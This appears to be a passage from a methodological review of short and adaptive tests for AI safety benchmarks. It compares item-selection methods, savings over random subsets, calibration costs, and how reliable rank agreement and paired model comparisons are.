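Researchers usually compare newer short tests with two collections of fixed subsets from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses *anchor points*, items that can each represent a group of similar items. Vivek and colleagues had introduced the idea for classification tasks, grouping items by models' confidence in the correct answer. Polo and colleagues need only the response matrix. They describe each item by its column of 1s and 0s, group similar columns with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep the item nearest the center of each group.

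Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its group. Suppose three anchors represent 200, 120 and 80 of a benchmark's 400 items, and a model passes the first two. Its estimated score is (200 + 120)/400 = 0.80, whereas a plain average of the three anchors would give 0.67. The estimate is accurate only if a new model's responses follow the groups found in earlier models' responses. Polo and colleagues warn that this can fail, for example when a model is specialized in one domain. In a second version, they cluster items by their IRT parameters instead, which they expect to be more stable.

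They also turn ability back into a benchmark score. Their formula, p-IRT, uses the actual marks for the n items that the model has answered and the predicted probability of a pass for each of the others:

estimated score = (number of 1s on the n items + sum of P over the other N − n items) / N

Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 items selected from a 400-item benchmark, and its probabilities of passing the other 380 add up to 330. Its estimated full score is (12 + 330)/400 = 0.855. Its 60% on the short test would be a poor estimate of the full score because the selected items are harder than average. Evaluators who only want to rank models can use θ directly, but those reporting a safety score need this kind of conversion.

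Polo and colleagues found that 100 selected items per benchmark gave scores within about two percentage points of the full result on average, including on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. But the IRT part of their method has a weak basis because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* points out, they estimated up to 15 traits from only 395 models.

For yes/no safety data, Spagliardi and colleagues define the distance between two items as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their columns in the response matrix. Two items that exactly the same models pass have distance 0, and two uncorrelated items have distance 1. A clustering algorithm (k-medoids) then picks k representative items to minimize the total distance from every item to its nearest representative. The score is a weighted average as before. The best 20 items need not be among the best 50, so an evaluator who extends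 a finished test may have to replace some of its items.

### Fixed subsets by information

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues built metabench by selecting items for their Fisher information. It has an average of 143 items for each of the six benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues used. A fixed subset has to serve both weak and strong models, so a designer who selects by information must decide which abilities the items should be informative about. Kipnis and colleagues divide the range of abilities into bins. Spagliardi and colleagues use the abilities of the models in their training data and try three rules.

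*Total Fisher information* is the simplest. For each item, one adds up its information over all training models, then takes the k items with the highest totals. The weakness of this rule is that all k items may be informative about the same models. Suppose there are two training models and three items:

| Item | Information about model 1 | Information about model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
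| Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For a two-item test, the rule picks X and Y, which provide almost no information about model 2.

*Marginal Fisher information* avoids this by adding one item at a time, always the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors:

sum over models of 1/√(information from the items selected so far)

X still comes first. Adding Y would bring the sum to 0.73 + 2.24 = 2.96, and adding Z would bring it to 0.95 + 1.20 = 2.15, so Z comes second. Compared with X and Y, X and Z give a slightly less precise estimate for model 1 and a much more precise one for model 2.

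The third rule, a version of marginal Fisher information *balanced by difficulty*, sorts the items by b into four equal groups and then selects from each group in turn. This guarantees some easy and some very hard items, even if the training models' results give little reason to include them. Those items may help with a new model that is much safer or less safe than the earlier ones, but some of the test is then taken up by items that are uninformative about most models.

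All three rules, like the adaptive loop, favor items whose discrimination the calibration has overestimated.

### Items on which models disagree

DISCO, a method by Rubinstein and colleagues, selects items on which models give diverse answers. The original compares the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. Developers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, and open-ended responses to harmful requests have no fixed options anyway. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore replace them with the entropy of the pass rate. If p is the share of models that respond safely to an item, then

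entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An item's entropy is 0.69 when half of the models respond safely, 0.33 when 90% do, and 0.06 when 99% do. The test consists of the k items with the highest entropy, which are those with pass rates closest to 50%. Each model's score is its plain average on these items.

Adapted DISCO requires no IRT calibration, which helps with only 29 or 77 models. However, the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the safer models are the ones that pass. An item that a faulty judge marks by coin toss would have near-maximum entropy and near-zero discrimination, so adapted DISCO would select it and the information-based methods would not. Spagliardi and colleagues call their versions of DISCO and anchor points simplified, so their results should not count for or against the original methods.

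### Calibrating an item from its text

Every method so far except random subsets requires earlier models' responses to each item. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark may not have a calibrated item bank, and that some safety-critical tasks may require comprehensive coverage instead of a selection of items.

Truong and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its wording instead of collecting these responses for each new question, a method they call *amortized calibration*. A language model (Llama 3 8B) converts each question, together with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns the list into a difficulty. They fit the formula on questions with known responses and can apply it to questions that no model has answered. Across their 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties described held-out responses about as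 well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

Truong and colleagues use the Rasch model, so their method predicts only an item's difficulty. It would not show which new items discriminate best, and the selection rules above depend most on discrimination.

They also trained a model to write questions of a requested difficulty, for cases where the bank has no item near the tested model's ability. The generator writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. On test prompts, the predicted difficulty differed from the target by 0.15 on average. But the same formula both chose the question and measured this difference, so the figure doesn't show how difficult the questions really are for models. A better check used AIR-Bench, where eight models that had played no part in the calibration answered both original and generated questions. Their abilities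 on the two sets correlated at 0.81, which is encouraging, but eight models are very few for estimating a correlation.

Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random testing, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 0.95. They simulated test-takers whose responses followed the Rasch model exactly, so these figures are probably close to a best case. Their finding that 31 questions were enough on AIR-Bench is also hard to reconcile with the Rasch model, in which each question provides at most 0.25 units of information. With abilities as spread out as in their simulation, 31 questions should give a reliability of no more than about 0.89.

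### Selecting by cost

Counting items is a poor way to measure a test's cost when some take far longer to answer than others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that an average question from one table-reading task costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. They measure cost in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and divide each item's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use. An item that provides 0.56 units of information and uses 2,000 tokens scores 0.28 units per thousand tokens. One that provides 0.30 units and uses 200 tokens scores 1.5, so it ranks higher.

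Their data covers 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. A single trait would be a crude description of so many different tasks, so each model has a general ability θ_g and three further abilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, which each item draws on to a different degree (K₁, K₂, K₃):

P = σ(a(θ_g + K₁θ₁ + K₂θ₂ + K₃θ₃ − b))

When a test measures several abilities, an item may be informative about only some of them, so there is no single information value to maximize. Krumdick and colleagues instead choose the item they expect to most reduce the uncertainty in their predictions of the model's other responses.

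The researchers calibrated on 55 models and tested the other ten, repeating this with 20 different splits. After 16 items, they could predict a model's scores on 112 tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. The 55 calibration models had answered items from these tasks, but the tested model had not. When the program took into account how many tokens each item used, the tokens needed to reach an error of 7% fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing only the items that used the fewest tokens did not work well.

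An error of seven points is small for a forecast about a task the model has never attempted, but far too large for ranking models on a saturated safety benchmark. The cost rule seems more useful for safety testing than the 16-item result. Krumdick and colleagues count only the evaluated model's tokens, but an evaluator could add the judge's fees or the processor time for generating a jailbreak. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, but a preliminary analysis suggested that the results apply to them too.

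### Adaptive or fixed?

Adaptive tests usually estimate ability more precisely than fixed tests of the same length, but the size of the advantage depends on the measure. Hofmann and colleagues compared metabench, a fixed test, with an adaptive test that had the same number of items. The tests' rank distances were nearly the same, at 8.7 for metabench and 8.6 for the adaptive test, but variation between checkpoints was 17.9 for metabench and 5.5 for the adaptive test. The adaptive test would therefore be much more useful for following one model through training, but hardly better for predicting ranks on another benchmark.

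The results for full-benchmark accuracy are less encouraging. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* compares how far four methods' estimates are from the accuracy on the whole bank. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, with the number of items in brackets. The ATLAS column uses a target standard error of 0.1, and the metabench column uses the first of its two published subsets.

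| Benchmark | Random | tinyBenchmarks | metabench | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.9 (100) | 5.0 (100) | 5.4 (133) | 4.8 (70) |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.7 (154) | 2.3 (48) |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 (100) | 1.9 (97) | 5.0 (93) | 2.0 (41) |
| GSM8K | 2.6 (100) | 2.8 (100) | 2.2 (237) | 3.9 (70) |
| ARC | 2.9 (100) | 3.1 (99) | 2.7 (145) | 3.2 (89) |

The random subsets do surprisingly well. tinyBenchmarks beats them only on HellaSwag, and ATLAS, which uses fewer items, beats them only on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A random subset's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so random subsets as short as the ATLAS tests would have errors of about 3.7 points on HellaSwag, where ATLAS has a much smaller error, and 3.1 on GSM8K, where ATLAS has a larger one. The reduction of up to 90% that ATLAS reports is relative to the full benchmark,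 and a random subset of 100 items achieves most of it.

Fixed subsets make models easier to compare, because anyone can check their responses to the same items one by one without relying on an IRT model. Two models that take an adaptive test may have few items in common, so comparing them depends on accurate difficulty estimates. ATLAS tests of two different models shared about 11% of their items on HellaSwag and 21% on GSM8K.

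Fixed subsets are also easier to run. An evaluator can send all the prompts at once and grade the responses later, using the same software as for the full benchmark. In an adaptive test, a judge has to grade each response before the evaluator can send the next prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection to evaluators who care most about efficiency and accurate rankings, and fixed subsets to those who care more about comparability and simplicity.

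The best argument for adaptive tests is that they reduce the exposure of individual items. Once a 100-item subset becomes the standard test, a developer can train a model on those items, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it safer in general. Adaptive tests spread exposure over more of the bank, but unevenly. ATLAS gave each model 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items, so the average item should appear in 0.7% of tests. The reported average is 3.9%, which makes sense only if it excludes items that no model received. In that case, about 1,060 items were used and the other 4,500 or so never appeared. An adaptive test without a random element would concentrate exposure further, since every model starts at θ = 0 and would get the same first item.

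None of the selection rules above requires a test to cover all of a benchmark's topics. A 41-item test drawn from AIR-Bench could include at most 41 of its 314 risk categories, and choosing items to maximize information might take several from the same category. The ATLAS paper recommends adding rules that balance content, and describes this as easier to do in an adaptive test than in a fixed subset. Such rules seem essential for safety testing, even if they make the test longer, because a model may fail in the categories that the short test leaves out.

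## How much do short tests save on safety benchmarks?

Published savings figures usually compare a short test with the full benchmark. Part of that saving would come from asking fewer questions, however they were chosen, and the rest comes from choosing them well. Comparing the short test with a random subset of the same length shows how much the selection method adds, and both psychometric studies of safety benchmarks include such a subset.

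### Results on six benchmarks

For each benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models and used the others to calibrate the items and build the fixed subsets. They then ranked the ten held-out models by short-test score and by full safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits and averaged the results. They aimed for a correlation of 0.90, which still allows several of the ten models to be out of order.

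| Benchmark | Models | All items | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Agreement of a random subset of that length | Random items for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 7–38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 52–260 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 10–17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 21–63 |
| WMDP (biology part) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 79–234 |
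| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 | About 556 |

The last column gives ranges because Spagliardi and colleagues report the random subset's agreement at only two test lengths. On AIR-Bench, agreement is 0.73 with 6 items and 0.93 with 38, so it passes 0.90 somewhere between those lengths.

The adaptive test reached the target on five of the six benchmarks. It saved 99.9% of the items on AIR-Bench, about 95% on Anthropic Red Team and HarmBench, 94% on WMDP and 80% on SimpleSafetyTests. The true savings may be slightly larger, because Spagliardi and colleagues tried only some test lengths. They conclude that adaptive selection cuts the number of items by "roughly two orders of magnitude" on benchmarks whose items vary a lot in discrimination. This is a poor summary of their table, since the reduction is about 950-fold on AIR-Bench but only 16-fold on WMDP.

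Small differences in these percentages can also mean large differences in test length. In their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Spagliardi and colleagues report that the adaptive test uses 99.7% fewer items than the full AIR-Bench and a fixed subset uses 99.0% fewer, which leaves about 17 and 57 items. In their preprint of June 2026, they report reductions of 99.9% and 99.8%, which leave about 6 and 11.

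The next table shows how closely rankings from fixed subsets matched the full ranking at the lengths where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The first three methods select items by Fisher information, while anchor points and DISCO need only the response matrix.

| Benchmark (items) | Marginal information | Marginal, balanced by difficulty | Total information | Anchor points | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
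| AIR-Bench (6) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Anthropic Red Team (51) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench (17) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (20) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| WMDP (78) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Selecting by total information averages 0.81 over these five benchmarks, the same as random selection, so item response theory gains nothing when used this way. Marginal information averages 0.88 and DISCO 0.87. DISCO, which doesn't use item response theory, matches the adaptive test on three benchmarks and is clearly worse on AIR-Bench and WMDP. These results hardly support Spagliardi and colleagues' description of methods without item response theory as "markedly less reliable", at least for DISCO.

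### How much of the saving comes from selection?

On AIR-Bench, 38 randomly chosen items give an agreement of 0.93 and save 99.3% of the 5,694 responses otherwise needed from each new model. Adaptive selection raises the saving to 99.9%, which is at most 32 fewer responses per model than random selection. The difference is larger on Anthropic Red Team, where adaptive selection saves up to 209 more responses out of 1,000, and on SimpleSafetyTests, where it saves up to 43 more out of 100. On HarmBench it saves no more than random selection.

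Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that random items do so well on AIR-Bench because the benchmark has few highly discriminating items and a random subset becomes more likely to include them as it grows. The numbers don't support this explanation, because even if AIR-Bench had 100 such items, a random subset of 38 would contain only 0.7 of them on average.

A likelier reason is that the models' full scores are far apart. Let σ be the standard deviation of those scores, p the average score, N the number of items in the benchmark and k the number in a random subset. If each model's sampling error is independent, the correlation between short and full scores is roughly

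r = √(σ² / (σ² + e²)), with e² = (p(1 − p)/k) · (1 − k/N)

Suppose, for illustration, that AIR-Bench has an average score of 0.60 and a σ of 0.20. About 26 random items would then give a correlation of 0.90. A saturated benchmark of 1,000 items, with an average of 0.97 and a σ of 0.02, would need about 240. These averages and spreads are invented, but both results fall within the ranges in the first table. Random subsets work well when models' scores differ a lot, while selecting items can help more when the scores are close together.

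Errors in the models' scores are not independent, because all models answer the same items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences. A random subset that happens to be easy raises nearly every model's score, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. As a result, most random subsets are accurate, but a few are badly wrong. This shared error matters a great deal for reporting a safety score and much less for ranking models.

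Ling and colleagues compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks, mostly of capability. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error in a model's score was 3.5 percentage points for random subsets, 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks, 6.5 for anchor points and 2.9 for their own method, BestRand. BestRand draws several random subsets from a larger pool of items, runs a few "probe" models on the pool, and keeps the subset on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This guards against an unlucky draw with little extra testing and no item calibration, though Ling and colleagues did not design it specifically for safety benchmarks.

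Rank correlation may understate how much careful question selection improves very short tests. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures how large the accuracy gap between two models must be before a short test reliably ranks them correctly. With 500 MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks and random selection both needed a gap of two percentage points. With ten questions, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points, which was better than random selection but far too coarse for most comparisons. Between 10 and 100 questions, this measure distinguished the better methods from random selection, while rank correlation hardly did.

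### Predicting where selection will help

Spagliardi and colleagues propose a simple diagnostic, the coefficient of variation (CV) of item discrimination, which is the standard deviation of a benchmark's discriminations divided by their mean. A high CV should mean that a few items separate the models much better than the rest, so choosing those items should work better than choosing at random. Random selection should do nearly as well when the CV is low, because all items are then about equally useful.

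The table shows the CV next to the adaptive test's advantage over a random subset in rank agreement, at the test lengths in the first table.

| Benchmark | CV | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.92 | +0.18 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | +0.13 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | +0.16 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of −0.31, or 0 without SafetyBench, so there is no sign here that the diagnostic works. But six benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the advantages come from tests of very different lengths. Spagliardi and colleagues call the diagnostic a rule of thumb and acknowledge that SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench don't fit. They count SafetyBench as a success because, with 19 items, methods based on item response theory reach about 0.71 there, compared with 0.46 for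 random selection. But both figures are well below 0.90, and an evaluator who wanted 0.90 and trusted the CV would have chosen the wrong method.

Calibrating on few models exaggerates the spread of discriminations, which inflates the CV. The two benchmarks with the highest CVs are also the two calibrated on only 29 models, so a high CV could mean that a benchmark has a few excellent items or that its calibration is poor.

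### Why do random items win on SafetyBench?

With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to calibrate SafetyBench. The two-parameter model has a difficulty and a discrimination parameter for each of the 11,435 items, or 22,870 parameters in total. Each item's parameters are estimated from only 19 responses, so chance can strongly affect the estimates. Suppose two of the 19 models fail an item for reasons unrelated to their ability. The probability that they are the two least able models is 1 in 171. Among 1,000 such items, about six would appear to separate the models perfectly, and a method that selects items for high discrimination would favor them.

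Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. They tested variational inference, the type of method Spagliardi and colleagues use.

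Poor calibration is probably part of the explanation, but other results from the same experiment complicate it. WMDP also had only 19 calibrating models, yet the adaptive test did slightly better than random selection on it. WMDP has a ninth as many items, so fewer of them can look good by chance. When Spagliardi and colleagues scored random SafetyBench items with the calibrated item parameters, agreement was 0.97, the same as for a plain average. The parameters were therefore good enough for scoring, so the problem must be which items the adaptive test selected.

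At just over 3,000 items, more than a quarter of the benchmark, the adaptive test still reached only 0.82. A fixed subset chosen by marginal information also reached 0.82, but the version that balances difficulty reached 0.91. This suggests the selected items covered too narrow a range of difficulty. They may also have covered the seven safety categories unevenly, and would then measure something different from the full score however well they were calibrated. Recalibrating AIR-Bench on random groups of 19 models could separate these explanations. If the adaptive test lost its advantage there too, the small number of models would be the most likely cause.

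It is also unclear which models' responses were used to calibrate the items. The main text of Spagliardi and colleagues' paper says only the training models' were, but Appendix B says the two-parameter model was fitted to each benchmark's "full binary response matrix", which includes the ten test models. The appendix may describe a separate fit, used for the figures on item discrimination. But if the adaptive tests used that fit, the test models' own responses helped to set the item parameters, and the reported agreement is too high. The effect should be largest with 29 models, where the test models would make up about a third of the calibration data. Selected items did worse than random ones on SafetyBench despite this possible advantage, so that finding holds, but the advantages of selection on the other benchmarks are less certain.

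### Results on eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide a second test, with up to 192 models and a clearer separation between calibration and testing. They calibrated and selected items on three quarters of the models and tested on the remaining quarter, repeating this for 20 random splits. A regression fitted on the calibration models converted each short test's result into an estimate of the full score. For comparison, they drew 100 random subsets of items at each length and applied the same regression. The regression makes the random baseline stronger than a plain average, and any remaining advantage comes from the choice of items.

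They built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each of three groups of benchmarks. Benchmarks in the same group tend to rank models in similar ways, except OR-Bench-Hard, which tends to rank them in the reverse order. The 75 items make up about 1.5% of the suite.

| 25-item test | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank agreement, selected | Rank agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
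| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. Selection reduces them by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the estimates as within about 5% of a standard deviation of the full result, which is almost certainly wrong. Errors that small would give a nearly perfect ranking, but agreement between 0.83 and 0.94 implies errors of roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. They probably meant about five percentage points.

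The adaptive test did best with very few items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18–34% lower error than ten random items, and their rank agreement was 0.92–0.94. That is 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks use. Since a random subset's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its length, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Adaptive selection therefore saves about 5 to 13 responses per benchmark compared with random selection.

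The adaptive test's advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random subsets estimated the full score at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. A full safety score counts every item equally, and a random subset is a fair sample of those items, while an adaptive test concentrates on the items that are most informative about ability. As the random subset grows, its sampling error falls, but the adaptive test's choice of items remains unrepresentative.

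When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined all eight benchmarks into one score, adaptive selection kept its advantage over random selection on longer tests. With 25 items each, the adaptive test had 22% lower error than the random one. Random selection needed about 55 items to match that error and 75 to 100 to match the adaptive test's rank agreement. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equally accurate.

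### Two answers for HarmBench

Both studies included HarmBench, but their results differed. Spagliardi and colleagues found that random items ranked models as well as selected ones, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage for ten adaptive items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that their efficiency results agree with the earlier study. The results do agree on the savings over the full benchmark, but not on how much selecting items helps on HarmBench.

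The studies measure success differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Selected items could estimate scores more accurately than random ones without ranking models any better. The studies also used different data. Spagliardi and colleagues used 400 items and graded responses from HELM, and calibrated on 67 models, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 items, ran the models themselves and calibrated on well over 100.

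Calibration on more models could plausibly explain the larger advantage, but nobody has tested this by running both procedures on the same response matrix. For now, evaluators should expect selection to save only a few responses per model on HarmBench.

### When does calibration pay for itself?

These savings leave out the cost of calibration, for which somebody has to run the full benchmark on many models. If that takes C responses, an adaptive test uses k responses per new model and the alternative uses r, the adaptive test becomes cheaper overall after

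n = C / (r − k)

new models. For AIR-Bench, 72 calibrating models answer 5,694 items each, which makes C about 410,000. An adaptive test of 6 items saves 5,688 responses compared with a full run, so 73 new models repay the calibration. Compared with 38 random items it saves only 32 responses, and repayment takes about 12,800 new models.

The table gives the same calculation for the five benchmarks on which the adaptive test reached 0.90. The last column uses the upper end of each range for random items. This favors adaptive testing, so the real number of models is probably higher.

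| Benchmark | Responses for calibration | New models to break even with full runs | New models to break even with random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 409,968 | 73 | At least 12,812 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67,000 | 71 | At least 321 |
| HarmBench | 26,800 | 70 | Never |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 6,700 | 84 | At least 156 |
| WMDP | 24,187 | 21 | At least 156 |

Compared with full runs, the break-even point is always slightly above the number of models used for calibration. A leaderboard could test that many models, and so could a developer with many checkpoints, provided that items calibrated on finished models also suit checkpoints. The comparison with random subsets is more relevant because anyone considering a short test could use a random subset instead. In that comparison, the break-even point for AIR-Bench is 12,800 models, far more than anyone would realistically test.

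Spagliardi and colleagues recommend their methods for benchmarks where each response is expensive. Higher prices put more money at stake, but they don't lower the break-even point, because the calibration responses cost more too. On cheap tests, the savings are tiny. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 for 370,000 responses in their multiple-choice runs. At that price, the 156 responses that selection can save on WMDP cost about four cents per model.

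Reusing public responses changes the calculation much more. Spagliardi and colleagues took the responses for four of their six benchmarks from HELM, so calibrating those four took only some computing time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their calibrations and short tests for eight benchmarks. With data like these, C is close to zero, and an adaptive test or a well-chosen fixed subset saves responses starting with the first new model.

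Free calibration data exist only for established benchmarks with the prompts and judges that the original evaluators used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that new settings and future models will require their own calibration. Each recalibration on new full runs adds to C. An evaluator without a suitable response matrix would usually do better to use a somewhat longer random subset, ideally with a check like BestRand's against an unlucky draw.

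## What does agreement with the full ranking prove?

Most of the savings reported for safety benchmarks depend on one target, a rank agreement of 0.90 among ten models. For ten models, Spearman's ρ is 1 − (sum of d²)/165, so a short test meets the target if the squared rank differences sum to 16 or less. The table shows some of the mistakes this allows. Its last column gives the number of model pairs, out of 45, that the short test puts in the wrong order.

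| Mistake in the short test's ranking | Sum of d² | ρ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model swaps places with a neighbour | 10 | 0.94 | 5 |
| The safest model drops to fourth | 12 | 0.93 | 3 |
| First swaps with third, and eighth with tenth | 16 | 0.90 | 6 |
| The safest model drops to fifth | 20 | 0.88 | 4 |

A developer who wanted the safest of the ten would pick the wrong model in all four cases, three of which meet the target.

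Spagliardi and colleagues average ρ over 70 to 100 random splits. This makes the figure more stable, but it describes typical groups of ten models, not any particular pair. With 77 models, two given models land in the same test group in only 1.5% of splits, so the short test could rank them in the wrong order every time and the average would hardly change. Random groups are also easier to rank than the models people usually want to compare, because neighbours in a random group are on average seven places apart in the ranking of all 77.

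A correlation from a single small group of models can be very uncertain. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the effects of changes in companies, compares a benchmark ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation is 0.92, but its 95% interval, found by resampling the real changes 2,000 times, runs from 0.50 to 0.92. The lower end may be too low, because resampling adds noise that mostly reduces the correlation. The same five models lead both rankings, but the order of the middle ranks changes easily.

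*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* finds a similar pattern in capability benchmarks, where short tests usually rank the top models more accurately than the middle ones because the top models' scores are further from most of the others. This probably doesn't hold for a saturated safety benchmark, where scores are most tightly clustered at the top.

### Scores, rankings and pairs

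Estimating a model's score, ranking a group of models and deciding between two named models are different tasks, and a short test can succeed at one and fail at another. Ling and colleagues found that 20% of the items already gave rankings close to the full ones, with an average rank correlation (ρ) of 0.930 over 70 benchmarks and four methods. Using half of the items raised the average only to 0.969, so they judge methods mainly by score error.

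Better score estimates often improve the ranking too. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict the full score with a regression that uses individual items and combinations of items. This gave smaller errors and higher rank correlations than existing methods, except when they had data from very few earlier models. An evaluator cannot tell from either measure whether the test has put two particular models in the right order.

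*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measures the smallest score gap between two models at which a short test orders them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items chosen as anchor points, this gap was six percentage points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, two tests of reasoning and knowledge. But the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is based on the number of reversed pairs) was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA.

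The correlation was probably higher on BIG-Bench Hard than on GPQA because a wider spread of scores raises it, and models' scores ranged from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45 on GPQA. Adding a few very unsafe models to a study would also raise the correlation, without making comparisons between similar models more reliable.

Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were less than five points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five points was at best the smallest gap that could be reliably detected with 25 items. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of pairs were too close for most methods to distinguish reliably. The 80% standard is also fairly lenient, since it allows one comparison in five to be wrong.

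### When should an evaluator report a tie?

If an evaluator has estimated the abilities of models A and B with separate tests, an approximate 95% interval for their difference is

(θ_A − θ_B) ± 1.96 · √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose two models' ability estimates are 0.9 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.20, which is about what 25 well-matched items with a discrimination of 2 provide. The interval for the difference is 0.4 ± 0.55, or −0.15 to 0.95. Because it includes zero, the evaluator should report a tie. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, about 30% of pairs differ by less than 0.55, and a test this precise will usually leave those pairs undecided. The real share of undecided pairs is probably higher, because the formula ignores errors in the item parameters.

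Someone who has to choose between the two models can still use the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends calculating the probability that one model's ability is higher than the other's, given their responses. In this example, that probability is about 92% if the errors are normally distributed.

A tie means that the data can't order two models, but they may still behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40-item tests could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of eight benchmarks. The other 41 pairs were too close in ability to distinguish, but the two models in the median pair still received different marks on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. The 99.5% is weaker evidence about safety rankings than it sounds, because a pair counts if it differs on only one benchmark, and the model that is ahead on that benchmark may be behind on another.

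With a fixed subset, an evaluator can compare two models item by item, which is often more informative than comparing their scores. Suppose A passes 90 of 100 items and B passes 84. The 95% intervals for their scores overlap (roughly 0.84 to 0.96 for A and 0.77 to 0.91 for B). If A passes everything that B passes and six more items, all six disagreements favour A, and two equally safe models would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time. But if A passes 16 items that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails, equally safe models would produce a split at least this uneven 33% of the time. Only the first case is reasonable evidence that A is safer, although the scores are the same in both.

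*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests how well models identify the meaning of a word in context, uses paired comparisons of this kind for its leaderboard. It correctly warns that two models can differ reliably even when their score intervals overlap. It also claims that a paired comparison can fail to show a reliable difference between models whose intervals don't overlap. This is wrong for ordinary normal intervals at the same confidence level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two scores' standard errors.

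### Intervals for ranks

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) extend paired comparisons to a whole leaderboard by testing each model against every other, with stricter significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In a group of ten, a model with two others significantly above it and five significantly below it has a rank interval of 3 to 5.

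The intervals depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 ways of phrasing the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, each model had a distinct rank. When they used the 57 subject averages, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The narrow intervals apply only to those questions and prompts, while the wider ones also allow for new subjects. Categories of harm in a safety benchmark are like subjects in MMLU, so an evaluator who wants to generalize to new kinds of harm needs the wider intervals.

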